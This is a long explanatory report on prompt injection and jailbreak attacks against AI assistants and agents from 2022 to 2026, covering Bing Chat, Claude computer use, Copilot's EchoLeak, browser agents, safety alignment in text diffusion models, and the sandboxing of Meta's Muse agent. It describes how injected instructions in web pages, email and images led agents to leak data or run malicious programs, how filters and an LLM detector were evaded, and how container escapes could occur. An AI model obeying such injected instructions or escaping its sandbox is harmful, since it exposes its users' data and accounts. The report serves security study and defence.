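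Many of these attacks worked on the first attempt, even when they contained spelling mistakes. However, Greshake and colleagues did not measure success rates, and their attacks on a code-completion tool became much less effective inside larger programs. They also used the mock assistants to show that injected text could spread by email and persist in an assistant's memory, the weakness that Forcepoint's researchers exploited in 2026. They reported their findings to OpenAI and Microsoft, but thought it was unclear whether they had found a new vulnerability, since it was already well known that text steers a language model. Some people had already put instructions for chatbots on their personal web pages, but no fraud is known to have followed.

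Image input opened another route for attacks. When OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March 2023, it said the model could interpret pictures, and it began giving ChatGPT's paying users that ability in September. Greshake and colleagues had no access to GPT-4's image input, so they tested smaller models built to imitate it and had some success in changing a model's behaviour with a picture. Doctored pictures only made older image-recognition systems produce wrong labels, whereas a chatbot with tools might carry out an instruction hidden in a picture. Greshake and colleagues advised developers to expect similar attacks on any additional kind of input.

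### Control of a computer

Anthropic released a test version of "computer use" on 22 October 2024. It let Claude 3.5 Sonnet look at screenshots, move the cursor, click and type. Developers had previously built special tools for models, but Claude could now try to use almost any program that a person could. It scored 14.9% on a standard set of computer tasks, on which people generally score 70–75%.

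Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* named prompt injection as a risk at launch, because anything on the screen might contain an instruction. The company advised users to run Claude on a separate virtual machine, limit its access to sensitive data and websites, and keep a person involved in sensitive tasks (quoted in Willison, 2024). Anthropic said it released computer use early so that it could start dealing with the safety problems while models were fairly weak, rather than first adding the ability to a model that posed much more serious risks.

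Two days after the launch, Martin (2024), a researcher at the security company HiddenLayer, published a demonstration in *Indirect Prompt Injection of Claude Computer Use*. In Embrace The Red's *ZombAIs*, Johann Rehberger showed that a web page could get Claude to download and start a program that gave him remote control of the computer. Claude did not go along with his first approach, but a simpler one worked. He used his own machine and program, so nobody was harmed. Willison (2024), in *ZombAIs*, thought the news should surprise nobody who had been paying attention. Following all of Anthropic's precautions would have limited the damage from such an attack, but it would also have greatly reduced what the assistant could do.

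### DeepSeek's open database and open model

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. R1 reasoned through problems before answering, rivalled OpenAI's o1 at low cost, and was free for anyone to download. The first security failure to make news after its release was an exposed database, which had nothing to do with these features. Researchers at Wiz found it within minutes of examining DeepSeek's internet-facing computers. It had no password and held more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys. Anyone who connected to it had full control of the data. DeepSeek secured it promptly after Wiz reported it. Wiz published its findings on 29 January, nine days after R1's release, according to Communications of the ACM. No theft has come to light, but other people may have found the database before it was secured, since it took Wiz only minutes.

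Measurements of R1's own weaknesses against rival models took longer to appear. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that agents built on R1-0528, an updated R1, were on average 12 times more likely than agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malicious programs and gave away login details. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models tested, although V3.1 was the most capable.

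The announcement also had a political purpose, since it quoted the US Commerce Secretary saying "American AI dominates". It gave no underlying rates for the 12-fold difference, so the higher rate could be 12% or 96%, for example. CAISI also ran the models on its own computers, as TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* pointed out, so the results exclude any filters in DeepSeek's own service.

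Even so, many people were using the models CAISI tested. Downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen nearly 1,000% since January. DeepSeek can improve its next model, but it cannot repair copies people have already downloaded. Openness alone doesn't explain the weak results. NIST later found that GLM-5.2, another freely downloadable Chinese model, might resist hijacking and jailbreaks better than the others it had tested.

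### Company email and the browser

Microsoft 365 Copilot, which went on general sale to businesses in November 2023, gave a model access to a company's email, documents and chats. Greshake and colleagues had expected email attacks on such assistants but couldn't test them on Copilot because they had no access to it. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft about EchoLeak, an attack in which one email from a stranger could make Copilot send out company data without the recipient clicking anything. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Microsoft finished fixing the flaw in May and Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June. *EchoLeak* (2025), a study of the case, reports no sign that criminals had used the attack.

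EchoLeak bypassed Microsoft's prompt-injection filter, its removal of suspicious links, and its list of approved web addresses. Link handling and address lists are ordinary code, so a company that runs the product on its own servers can fix them for all customers at once. These fixes do not make the model better at distinguishing instructions in a stranger's email from those of its user.

Browser access made attacks more dangerous because users are usually logged in to their accounts there. Anthropic noted that an attacker could also misuse a browser agent's ability to open pages, fill in forms, click buttons and download files. Perplexity released its AI browser, Comet, in July 2025, and about six weeks later Brave, a rival browser maker, published an indirect injection that worked against it. Anthropic was more cautious and first offered its Chrome extension to 1,000 subscribers because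 of security concerns, as *Anthropic's auto-clicking AI Chrome extension raises browser-hijacking concerns* reported.

OpenAI launched its ChatGPT Atlas browser in October. In *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, Willison (2025) complained that the launch announcement said too little about prompt injection. OpenAI's security chief then addressed the issue in a long post on Twitter. In December the company acknowledged that the problem might never be fully solved.

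| Launch | Release to first public demonstration | Release to first known malicious use | Discovery to effective fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter bot using GPT-3, September 2022 | About a day | About a day, if pranks count | No complete fix |
| Bing Chat, February 2023 | 1 day by its own user; weeks through a web page | None known | No complete fix |
| Image input to GPT-4, 2023 | Before wide release, on smaller models | None known | No complete fix |
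| Claude computer use, October 2024 | 2 days | None known | No complete fix |
| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | 9 days, for the database | None known | Prompt for the database; none for copies already downloaded |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, November 2023 | At most 19 months | None known | About 4 months for EchoLeak |
| AI browsers, 2025 | About 6 weeks for Comet | None known | No complete fix |

The 19 months for Copilot is an upper limit because it is measured to the publication of EchoLeak, and someone may have demonstrated an attack earlier. It may also reflect the fact that only businesses could buy Copilot, while anyone with an account could attack Bing Chat. For prompt injection in general, the third interval began in September 2022 and has not ended more than four years later.

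### Why repairing a model differs from patching software

An online shop can fix SQL injection in its search box by rewriting the line of code that inserts the customer's text into a database query. Copilot's tendency to follow instructions in emails has no equivalent line to rewrite. It comes from the same parameters that let the model summarise emails, so developers can't simply remove it. Instead, they train the model on examples of attacks and hope that it will also resist attacks it wasn't trained on.

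Anthropic had trained the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in this way, and it resisted familiar attacks much better than its predecessor. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks specifically for it, developing them on one set of office tasks and testing them on others. The strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of attempts and the strongest new one in 81%, according to NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. The new attacks also worked in simulated banking, travel and messaging, so an attacker may not need to know much about the particular product.

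Retraining can also change a model's behaviour unintentionally. In a test of browser agents without added safeguards, 5.9% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, VentureBeat reported in 2026. The figure for the later Mythos 5 was 29.7%, according to Anthropic's system card, or test report, for Claude Opus 5. The two tests appear to be the same, since both sources give 31.5% for a third model, Opus 4.8.

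An outside review, Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, criticised Anthropic for reporting setbacks like this decline quietly beneath a reassuring headline, and found comparable ones in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5. No attack on Mythos 5 succeeded in the browser test when Anthropic's strongest safeguards were switched on.

The next version also had mixed results. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 treated political questions more even-handedly than Mythos 5 and handled some conversations about self-harm better. But it did worse in long conversations about surveillance, biological weapons and violent extremism, though added safeguards reduced the difference. A developer who fixes one weakness therefore has to test everything else again, even though these results don't show that any particular fix caused the declines, since the two versions differ in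 many ways.

Filters are easier to change, but attackers can keep rewording an attack until a version gets through. Using another language model as the filter helps only partly. In 2022 Willison gave an example in which such a detector reported no attack because the text it was inspecting contained an instruction to do so.

A further difference is that a parameterised query stops SQL injection every time, whereas a model resists an attack with some probability. An attacker who fails can try again. If every try had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k tries would be

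1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported that a strong attack succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time. The formula then predicts 38% after 10 tries and 99% after 100, but the measured figures were 33.6% and 63%. The formula overestimates because tries are not independent. A model may resist almost every time in one situation and give way easily in another. CAISI found the same pattern when it repeated five kinds of attack 25 times each. The average success rate rose from 57% to 80%, while the formula would have predicted nearly 100%. Testers therefore have to repeat attacks, because they cannot calculate the result from the success rate of a single attempt.

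Attackers can also spread their attempts over many victims. If 100,000 agents read a page containing an attack that works 0.2% of the time, about 200 would follow the attacker's instructions, though the model would seem perfectly safe to most users.

### The rates have fallen

Developers have nevertheless made progress. In November 2025 Anthropic tested its browser agents with an automated attacker that got 100 attempts in each setting. Improving the safeguards lowered the attacker's success rate more than switching to a newer model did. Against Sonnet 4, the attacker succeeded 13.8% of the time with the model alone, 10.7% with the browser extension's original safeguards and 2.0% with improved ones. Against the newer Opus 4.5, the rates were 8.0%, 7.6% and 1.4%.

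The models themselves improved sharply in 2026. The system card for Opus 5, from July, compares it with Opus 4.8, released in May, on the same tests. These figures are for both models with extended reasoning switched on:

| Test | Opus 4.8 alone | Opus 5 alone | Opus 5 with added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collected attacks, at least one success in 15 tries | 5.5% | 2.0% | Not given |
| Coding, share of attempts | 7.03% | 0.56% | 0.18% |
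| Controlling a computer, share of attempts | 7.14% | 0.54% | 0.25% |
| Browsing, share of attempts | 31.5% | 3.70% | 0% |

Progress was uneven across the industry. The collected attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol within 15 tries 20.0% of the time, hardly better than the 20.8% for GPT-5.5. Anthropic ran this comparison and has an interest in the outcome, although Gray Swan, a security company, built the test with two government institutes and several developers. According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reported in October that its newer GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones, which means about one in 35 indirect injections succeeded. OpenAI and Anthropic used different tests, so these numbers do not show which company's latest model is safer.

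Older tests have become too easy. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) states that the company's latest models have saturated the commonly used tests, meaning their scores are too high to distinguish one model from another. Anthropic retired one benchmark for the same reason. The Decoder suggested that Opus 5 might have solved prompt injection in browsers.

The early demonstrations also did less harm than headlines suggested. No known mass attack followed the publication of the attacks on Bing Chat, computer use or Copilot. Microsoft had fixed EchoLeak before the details became public, and early computer use was too slow and unreliable to attract many users. This somewhat supports Anthropic's case for releasing a risky ability while it is still weak. The lack of known mass attacks is weaker evidence that the products were secure, since a victim may never find out that their assistant leaked a file.

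### What a rate on a fixed test leaves out

A fixed test measures resistance only to the attacks it includes. Anthropic commissioned an outside firm to test an automatic safety check in Claude Code, its programming agent. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attacks succeeded. If those runs had been independent, the true success rate for attacks of that kind would be below about 0.4%, with 95% confidence. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) recounts that Rehberger then succeeded roughly 60–80% of the time in a small sample. Both results can be correct, because Rehberger used an attack designed for this target.

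A single attack success rate can also obscure large differences between settings. Attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded 0.45% of the time when it was coding, 0.82% when it was controlling a computer and 29.7% when it was using a browser. Earlier in 2026, VentureBeat reported that Opus 4.6 had resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it worked through a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards.

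Averages also give minor and serious harms equal weight. CAISI's 57% average included both attacks that sent a harmless email and attacks that ran a malicious program. The harmless email was one of five tasks, so a company that stopped only those emails could lower such an average by up to 20 percentage points without preventing any serious harm.

Long-term trends are also hard to judge because the tests changed. Opus 4.5 scored 8.0% in late 2025, and the newer Sonnet 4.6 scored 50.7% in the browser test that Anthropic used in 2026. Because the tests were different, the higher score doesn't show that Anthropic's models became easier to attack.

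The tests can also exaggerate the danger. In Anthropic's coding and computer-use tests, the attacker practises on the same scenarios and gets 200 attempts at each. A real attacker usually doesn't know how the victim has set up the agent, and repeated failures may attract attention. But real attackers can choose their targets, and they far outnumber any company's testers. In a public competition that CAISI helped to analyse, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts on 13 leading models and succeeded against every model at least once, according to NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. *FrontierBreach*, by PromptArmor, which sells protection against such attacks, reports successful attacks on models from every major provider, including Google's Gemini 4.

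For a new model family, the origin of the test attacks matters most. The Gray Swan test uses 1,130 attacks that its makers chose because those attacks had worked on several existing models. If a model that generates text in a different way resists all of them, it may be more secure, or attackers may not have started writing attacks for it yet.

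## 2025 to 2026: whether safety training carries over to text diffusion models

Text diffusion models are a good test of this problem because they do not write from left to right, and nearly all safety training and known attacks are designed for models that do. Since 2025, several research groups have measured how reliably these models refuse harmful requests, mostly by testing small open models.

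### Filling in a masked answer

Suppose a user asks where the cat is, and the answer will be "The cat is asleep on the sofa". An autoregressive model writes "The", then "cat", and so on to the end. A text diffusion model starts with seven blanks, called masks. On each pass it computes probabilities for every blank at once, using the question and any words already in place on either side. The software keeps the guesses with the highest probabilities and leaves the other positions blank for the next pass. A run might go like this:

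| Pass | Answer so far |
|---|---|
| Start | ▢ ▢ ▢ ▢ ▢ ▢ ▢ |
| 1 | ▢ cat ▢ ▢ ▢ ▢ sofa |
| 2 | The cat is ▢ ▢ the sofa |
| 3 | The cat is asleep on the sofa |

The model needed three passes for seven words, and the last word of the sentence helped determine the words before it. Words chosen in the same pass can't depend on each other, so if "on the sofa" and "in the garden" are both likely, the model may produce "on the garden". More passes reduce such errors but take longer.

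Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *A2D*, describe how developers train these models. They take a finished text, pick a masking rate λ at random between 0 and 1, and mask each token with that probability. The model then has to restore the masked tokens, and training reduces the average value of

(1/λ) × Σ −log q(xᵢ | the partly masked text),

where the sum runs over the masked positions and q is the probability the model gives to the correct token. Because λ varies, the model practises on texts that are almost blank and on texts that are almost complete.

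The model usually writes longer answers in blocks, finishing one before starting the next. The blocks therefore follow normal reading order, even though the words inside them do not. DiffusionGemma, which Google released in June 2026, writes blocks of 256 tokens in about 12 passes each. It starts from random words instead of masks, as *Audio-Native Speech Recognition with a Frozen Discrete-Diffusion Language Model* (2026) explains. On each pass it keeps the words it is confident about and replaces the rest with new random ones.

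The main attraction of text diffusion models is speed. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) gives the model's average speed as 1,479 tokens a second for one user on one chip, compared with 204 for Gemma 4, the autoregressive model that Google converted into DiffusionGemma. The advantage disappears when about 32 people use the same chip at once.

### Who can use these models

The most capable commercial text diffusion model is Mercury 3, which Inception released on 19 October 2026. Any developer can use it through Inception's service or several resellers, and it also has a public chat page. Inception's *Diffusion at Scale* reports better benchmark results than GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, two fast models from OpenAI and Anthropic, at four to eight times their speed. Early customers use Mercury 3 for customer support, tutoring and agents that navigate websites. Inception's *Introducing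 Mercury 2.5* says thousands of developers had already built products with Mercury 2. The Mercury 3 announcement includes prices, speeds and benchmark scores but no safety test results, even though agents that read web pages are exposed to prompt injection.

DiffusionGemma is free to download, modify and sell. O'Donoghue and Flennerhag (2026) announced it on 10 June in *DiffusionGemma*, and its download page later showed about 1.95 million downloads in a month. NVIDIA offers an open family of models, Nemotron Diffusion, with up to 35 billion parameters (the numbers set during training). Google also has a closed model, Gemini Diffusion. Safety researchers have mostly used two smaller open models, LLaDA (8 billion parameters) and Dream (7 billion). *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026) calls LLaDA the default choice for research on text diffusion models.

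### Shallow alignment

In autoregressive models, safety training mostly changes the first few words of an answer. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues named this "shallow alignment" (alignment means training a model to behave as its developers intend). Such a model has learned to begin its answer to a dangerous request with a refusal. If the answer begins without one, the model continues much as it would have before safety training.

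Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. A model that predicts the next word learns to continue whatever it has begun in the same style and on the same subject, which they call autoregressive consistency. This makes ordinary writing coherent, and it also means that even a model without safety training will usually finish a refusal if someone supplies the opening.

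As a result, nearly all the learning in safety training happens at the first words of a response. In the simplest kind of training, the correction to the score of the right next token is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. Suppose developers train a model to answer "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that". At first the model gives "I'm" a probability of 2%, so 1 − p is 0.98. After "I'm sorry, but I can't", it already gives "help" a probability of 97%, so 1 − p is 0.03.

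Lyu and colleagues turn this into a theorem. If the untrained model gives every later token a probability above 1 − ε, then at the start of safety training the effect of any small change in the parameters on those later probabilities is less than

C × √(2ε),

where C limits how strongly the model's internal scores can respond to such a change. With ε = 0.02, the bound is a fifth of C.

Lyu and colleagues checked the assumption on two autoregressive models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using 256 harmful requests that each had a refusal and a harmful answer. In both refusals and harmful answers, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions but levelled off well below the value the theorem requires. They argue that a probability of around 0.5 is already high for ordinary language, since there are many ways to say the same thing. That is reasonable, but with ε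 = 0.5 the bound is C, which means no reduction. The measurements therefore support the general explanation but do not meet the theorem's conditions.

If the explanation is right, shallow alignment protects users only when the model writes the opening of an answer first. A diffusion model may fill in the opening words late, so it could put a refusal at the top of an answer after it had already filled in the harmful part below. Whether this happens depends on what the model learned about filling order, so researchers had to measure it.

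### Two defences from September 2025

Jeung and colleagues tested LLaDA, Dream and an improved version of LLaDA called LLaDA-1.5. To see how long the protection lasted, they compared two safety-trained versions of LLaDA with the version that had no such training. They took 150 harmful requests, filled in a harmful answer one token at a time, and at each step measured how much the versions' predictions differed. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

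D = Σ q_trained(v) × log(q_trained(v) / q_base(v)),

summed over every token v that could come next. It is zero when safety training has made no difference. If training had raised the chance of a refusal from 1% to 90%, and there were only two possible outcomes, D would be about 3.8.

The divergence was high in the first few steps and then fell quickly, whether the software filled in the answer from left to right, in order of confidence or at random. Diffusion models therefore have their own form of shallow alignment, which depends on how early a token appears in the process.

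The proposed defence, A2D, trains a model to stop wherever harmful text appears in its answer. The researchers masked random parts of harmful answers and trained the model to fill every gap with the marker that normally ends an answer. They also included masked safe answers, for which the model had to restore the original text as usual. Because the masks could fall anywhere and cover any proportion of an answer, the model was trained to stop at the beginning, middle or end.

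In *DiffuGuard*, Li, Nie and colleagues (2025) changed how the software chooses which guesses to keep, without changing the models' parameters. They had found that words of refusal and compliance often competed in the same pass, and that always keeping the most confident guesses tended to discard the refusal. DiffuGuard adds some randomness to the choice, mostly in the first passes. It then checks the first block for signs that the request's wording has misled the model, and rewrites part of the block if necessary.

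Researchers placed the word "Sorry" at the start of an answer at different points in a 64-step generation process. The earlier they placed it, the more it reduced the share of harmful answers.

The table shows the average share of attacks that succeeded. The two studies used different attacks, so their figures are comparable only within each study.

| Model | Before A2D | After A2D | Before DiffuGuard | DiffuGuard alone | DiffuGuard with a safety reminder |
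|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 60.2% | 6.8% | 47.1% | 31.1% | 17.5% |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 58.4% | 9.1% | 46.7% | 32.0% | 13.4% |
| Dream | 40.2% | 2.8% | 34.9% | 7.6% | 9.4% |
| MMaDA | Not tested | Not tested | 62.7% | 40.4% | 18.3% |

A2D worked best against an attack designed for diffusion models. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time against all three models before A2D and at most 3.5% of the time afterwards. A2D had little effect on the models' usefulness. LLaDA's average score fell from 66.6 to 66.2 on general knowledge and reasoning and from 41.4 to 40.6 on mathematics, while its coding score rose. In a test of harmless questions worded to sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process, none of the A2D models refused any.

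A harder test used 70 long, harmless prompts. LLaDA answered 56% of them before A2D and 47% after. Dream answered only 14% even before A2D, so some of its apparent safety came from refusing harmful and harmless requests alike.

According to the paper's summary, DiffuGuard cut the average attack success rate across all four models from 47.9% to 14.7%, but that result includes a safety reminder added to the model's instructions. DiffuGuard alone lowered it to 27.8%, and the reminder alone, an older and much simpler defence, lowered it to about 33%.

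DiffuGuard lowered LLaDA's score on school mathematics problems from 74.7% to 71.7%, and Li and colleagues found almost no loss of speed. However, its check on the first block compares the model's reaction to the whole prompt with its reaction to the plain request inside it, and that request is easier to isolate in an experiment than in a service open to the public. Without this check, one attack designed for diffusion models succeeded against LLaDA 98% of the time instead of 52%.

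### What later work confirmed

*Beyond Token Positions* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studied LLaDA and Dream again and reached the same conclusion about timing. When the models refused, typical words such as "sorry" appeared mostly in the first 8% of steps.

Another experiment separated the effect of when words appear during generation from that of where they sit in the answer. The version of LLaDA without safety training gave unsafe answers to 86% of harmful requests. Placing a short refusal at the start of the blank answer before generation began cut that share to 8%, and placing it three-quarters of the way through cut it to 42%. The effect was weaker in Dream, where the unsafe share fell from 66% to 11% with the refusal at the start and to 60% with it three-quarters of the way through. Words present early in generation therefore influence the outcome wherever they sit in the answer,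 though the opening position still matters most.

In 98% of LLaDA's unsafe answers, a refusal word was at some point the most likely choice for one of the first 16 positions. But the software fixed such a word in place in only 4% of these answers, compared with 98% of the safe ones. A refusal word remained the most likely choice for about 7 steps on average in unsafe answers, compared with 21 in safe ones.

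Wang and colleagues proposed keeping a refusal word once it had ranked first for three steps in a row. The method needed no retraining and hardly affected other scores, but it helped only moderately. On one set of disguised requests, unsafe answers fell from 40.5% to 34.0% for LLaDA and from 26.5% to 12.8% for Dream.

The studies differ on how weak these models were to begin with. Jeung and colleagues found that the attack designed for diffusion models succeeded against LLaDA 82% of the time on a standard list of requests. Wang and colleagues, using an attack of the same name on the same list and model, found 9%. Different settings probably explain the gap, because the studies' results also differ on tests that involve no attack. Dream solved 77% of school mathematics problems in Li and colleagues' study and 29% in Wang and colleagues'. One likely cause is the length of the answers. Jeung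 and colleagues allowed 512 tokens and found that attacks worked less often on shorter answers, while Wang and colleagues used 128 in at least some experiments. The three studies are still good evidence that the early steps matter most, but these differences make them weak evidence of how often an attack would succeed against a real service.

Attack studies have found that diffusion models resist some attacks written for autoregressive models but not others. *Safer by Diffusion, Broken by Context* (2026) reports a successful attack on Gemini Diffusion, a closed model.

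### Larger models

Google says more about safety than Inception does, but gives no rates. *diffusiongemma 26B A4B it*, the page that accompanies the download, states that staff tested the model without filters and that it produced "minimal policy violations". The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) uses the same phrase about the autoregressive original. The DiffusionGemma page also says the result held "across all model sizes", although DiffusionGemma comes in only one size. Google seems to have adapted the passage from its description of Gemma 4, so readers can't tell how much of it is based on tests of the diffusion version.

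Earlier Gemma models show why a new architecture needs its own safety results. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) tested three generations, all autoregressive, using attack prompts that a program repeatedly improved. The attacks succeeded about 19% of the time against Gemma 2, 34% against Gemma 3 and 12% against Gemma 4. Gemma 3 was the first to accept images, and the study suggests that the changes this required may have disturbed its safety training. Gemma 4 also accepts images, so Google evidently dealt with the problem. Prompts developed against Gemma 3 worked on Gemma 4 only 2.4% of the time, compared with about 12% for prompts developed against Gemma 4 itself.

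### A new architecture or thin training

These results may mean that each architecture needs its own safety training. The best evidence is a comparison in the A2D study, where the researchers also gave the models ordinary refusal training, using harmful requests from the same collection that A2D used. Ordinary training reduced the average attack success rate against LLaDA only from 60.2% to 51.5%, while A2D reduced it to 6.8%. The amount of safety data can hardly explain this difference, so the way the training used the data must matter.

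But this does not show that the problem is specific to diffusion models. Autoregressive models have shallow alignment too, and Lyu and colleagues recommend a similar remedy for them, training them to return to a refusal from any point in an answer. A more general method, training a model to prefer better answers, also cut the rate against LLaDA to 21.6% and against Dream to 22.7%, although it did much less for LLaDA-1.5. The step-by-step measurements in the A2D study cover only diffusion models, so they can't show that the protection fades faster than in a similar autoregressive model.

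The other reading is that these were small research models with little safety training, and the differences between them support this. Li and colleagues found that a set of ready-made attack prompts succeeded 3% of the time against Dream, 24% against LLaDA and 73% against MMaDA. All three fill in masks in much the same way, so most of that spread must come from something else, such as their training. Dream's developers started from an autoregressive model, Qwen2.5, which may have helped it resist these attacks.

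LLaDA's safety training was also uneven. In Wang and colleagues' study, the trained version gave unsafe answers to 1% of plain harmful requests on one standard list and 29% on another. These requests used no disguise or trick, so the training was probably too narrow, regardless of the architecture. But Dream refused almost every plain request in the A2D study, and the diffusion-specific attack still succeeded against it 84% of the time. More training of the usual kind might not have prevented those failures.

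Both explanations are probably partly right. The ability to refuse a plain request seems to carry over to diffusion models, at least when developers train for it. Resistance to attacks that exploit the new writing order does not come automatically, and no one yet knows how much of the weakness would remain in a large model with thorough safety training.

### The comparison that would separate them

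DiffusionGemma makes a suitable experiment possible. Google built it from the finished version of Gemma 4, safety training included, and the result can still write from left to right. Testers could therefore compare three cases using the same harmful requests, answer length and judge:

| Comparison | What a rise in harmful answers would indicate |
|---|---|
| Gemma 4 with DiffusionGemma writing left to right | The conversion weakened the safety training |
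| DiffusionGemma writing left to right with DiffusionGemma using diffusion | The writing order itself weakens the protection |

If the rates stayed the same in both comparisons, the failures of LLaDA and Dream would look more like the result of limited training. The testers would have to write new attacks for each case, since prompts developed for Gemma 4 could make the diffusion version look safer than it is. They would also have to check whether the harmful answers would help an attacker, because some of DiffusionGemma's might be wrong. On a hard mathematics test, DiffusionGemma scores 69% when it uses diffusion and 84% when it writes from left to right, while Gemma 4 scores 88%.

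The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* already compares these three cases on 20 tests of ability. None of them measures safety, but the same set-up would also work for safety tests.

The result would not settle the question for every diffusion model. DiffusionGemma can replace words in which it has low confidence, whereas LLaDA normally keeps a word once it is filled in, so an early mistake may do less damage in DiffusionGemma. DiffusionGemma's blocks are also long enough to hold a whole refusal. For models like LLaDA, researchers would need to train an autoregressive model and a diffusion model from scratch, with the same size, text and safety examples. They could then increase the amount of safety training in stages. If the gap between the two models closed, too little safety training would be the better explanation. If it remained, the diffusion architecture would need its own safety training.

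## 2026: personal agents reach millions of users

Muse, the personal agent that Meta launched on 8 September 2026, combines most of the abilities that had made earlier products risky. It reads email, browses the web, remembers what its user tells it and makes purchases. Anthropic had first offered its Chrome extension to 1,000 people, but Muse had 2.5 million downloads in its first 13 days, according to an estimate by the research firm Sensor Tower cited in *Meta patched Muse’s zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility* (Columbus, 2026). On 21 October Mark Zuckerberg said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts.

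### A design that assumes the agent will be attacked

Meta's staff had been using Muse since early 2026. In *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, which Meta published on launch day, Sheasha (2026) admits that letting the agent run unattended with staff inboxes and calendars "didn't always work out as planned". Meta trained the model to be aware of prompt injection, but designed the rest of the system on the assumption that an attacker might still take over the agent, much as the NCSC and NCC Group had advised.

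Each user gets a virtual machine, which is software that behaves like a separate computer but shares a physical server with many others. Inside the virtual machine, the agent runs in a container, a closed-off area with its own files and few permissions. The user's saved passwords and access tokens are in the virtual machine but outside the container. Two other components are also outside the container. Filters check the model's inputs and outputs for signs of prompt injection, and a program called Sentinel checks everything the agent tries to send out.

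When a user asks Muse to email a plumber, the agent writes the message and attaches a placeholder for the token that gives access to the email account. Sentinel checks the request and may ask the user for approval. Mathrubhumi lists emails, purchases and money transfers among the actions Sentinel holds for approval. If the request is allowed, Sentinel replaces the placeholder with the real token as the message leaves. An attacker who controls the agent therefore finds no real token to steal.

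The attacker could still make the agent ask Sentinel to send something harmful. Stopping this depends on Sentinel flagging it as risky and on the user reading the question before approving the request.

The container keeps a hijacked agent away from its own user's credentials, and the virtual machine protects other users and Meta's internal systems. Both depend on Linux, an operating system decades older than AI agents. The container shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with everything else in the virtual machine, so a flaw in the kernel can let the agent out of the container.

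Before launch, Meta paid selected researchers to attack Muse through a bug bounty programme, which it opened to everyone on launch day. The programme offered up to $300,000 for a flaw and up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection affecting a single user, so Meta evidently did not consider prompt injection solved.

### The rush before launch

Meta had found serious problems in the virtual machine barrier only weeks earlier. *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* (Koebler, 2026) drew on internal posts, security documents and an anonymous source at Meta. Several of the flaws were in the Linux virtualisation software that Muse runs on. According to the source and the documents, at least one could have let an ordinary Muse user reach sensitive internal Meta databases. At least one was related to a flaw that had gone unnoticed in that software for 16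 years until researchers found it in July.

Zuckerberg learned of the problem, and on 27 August several teams began what an internal post called a "mad dash" to fix it. They cut the number of services that agents could reach and restricted the network addresses that the agents' host computers could connect to. Muse launched 12 days after the work began.

Three Meta executives described the effort in a post on 18 September, ten days after the launch. They wrote that hosting and running agents for users was "a fundamentally different paradigm" for the company, and that a sudden rise in reported escapes from virtual machines had prompted the work. The work took a "handful of weeks and weekends". Since it began less than two weeks before the launch, some of it probably continued after the public started using Muse, which would mean that Meta knowingly launched with security debt.

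### Five disclosures in 73 days

The first public attack targeted Muse's Mac app, which Meta released on 17 September. With the user's permission, the app gives Muse access to the computer's files, messages, notes and calendar. On 21 September Patrick Wardle, who runs the Objective-See Foundation and once worked for the US National Security Agency, showed that malware with no special macOS permissions could use a hidden setting to capture the token that controlled Muse. He then used a hijacked session to locate a linked iPhone and start a Bluetooth scan from it.

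Meta removed the setting within a day, and Wardle confirmed the fix on 22 September. David Singleton of Meta pointed out that the attack was local, meaning the attacker already had to be running a program on the victim's Mac. This made it much less dangerous than an attack through a web page. But Wardle noted that a criminal could get a program running by tricking someone into pasting in a command. Muse also made access to a Mac more valuable, since an attacker could go from one infected computer to a phone and to accounts elsewhere.

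Also on 22 September, James (2026) published *I asked Meta's Muse for its filesystem*, which describes how he simply asked Muse for its files and received 6.8 gigabytes, apparently the whole file system of the container assigned to his session. The files included Muse's internal documentation, the code that connects it to other services, memory files, logs and some key files. James had asked for his own agent's files and sent them to his own Google Drive, so no other user's data was exposed. Meta had designed the container on the assumption that its contents were at risk. Still, access to internal documentation can help attackers become familiar with an agent faster.

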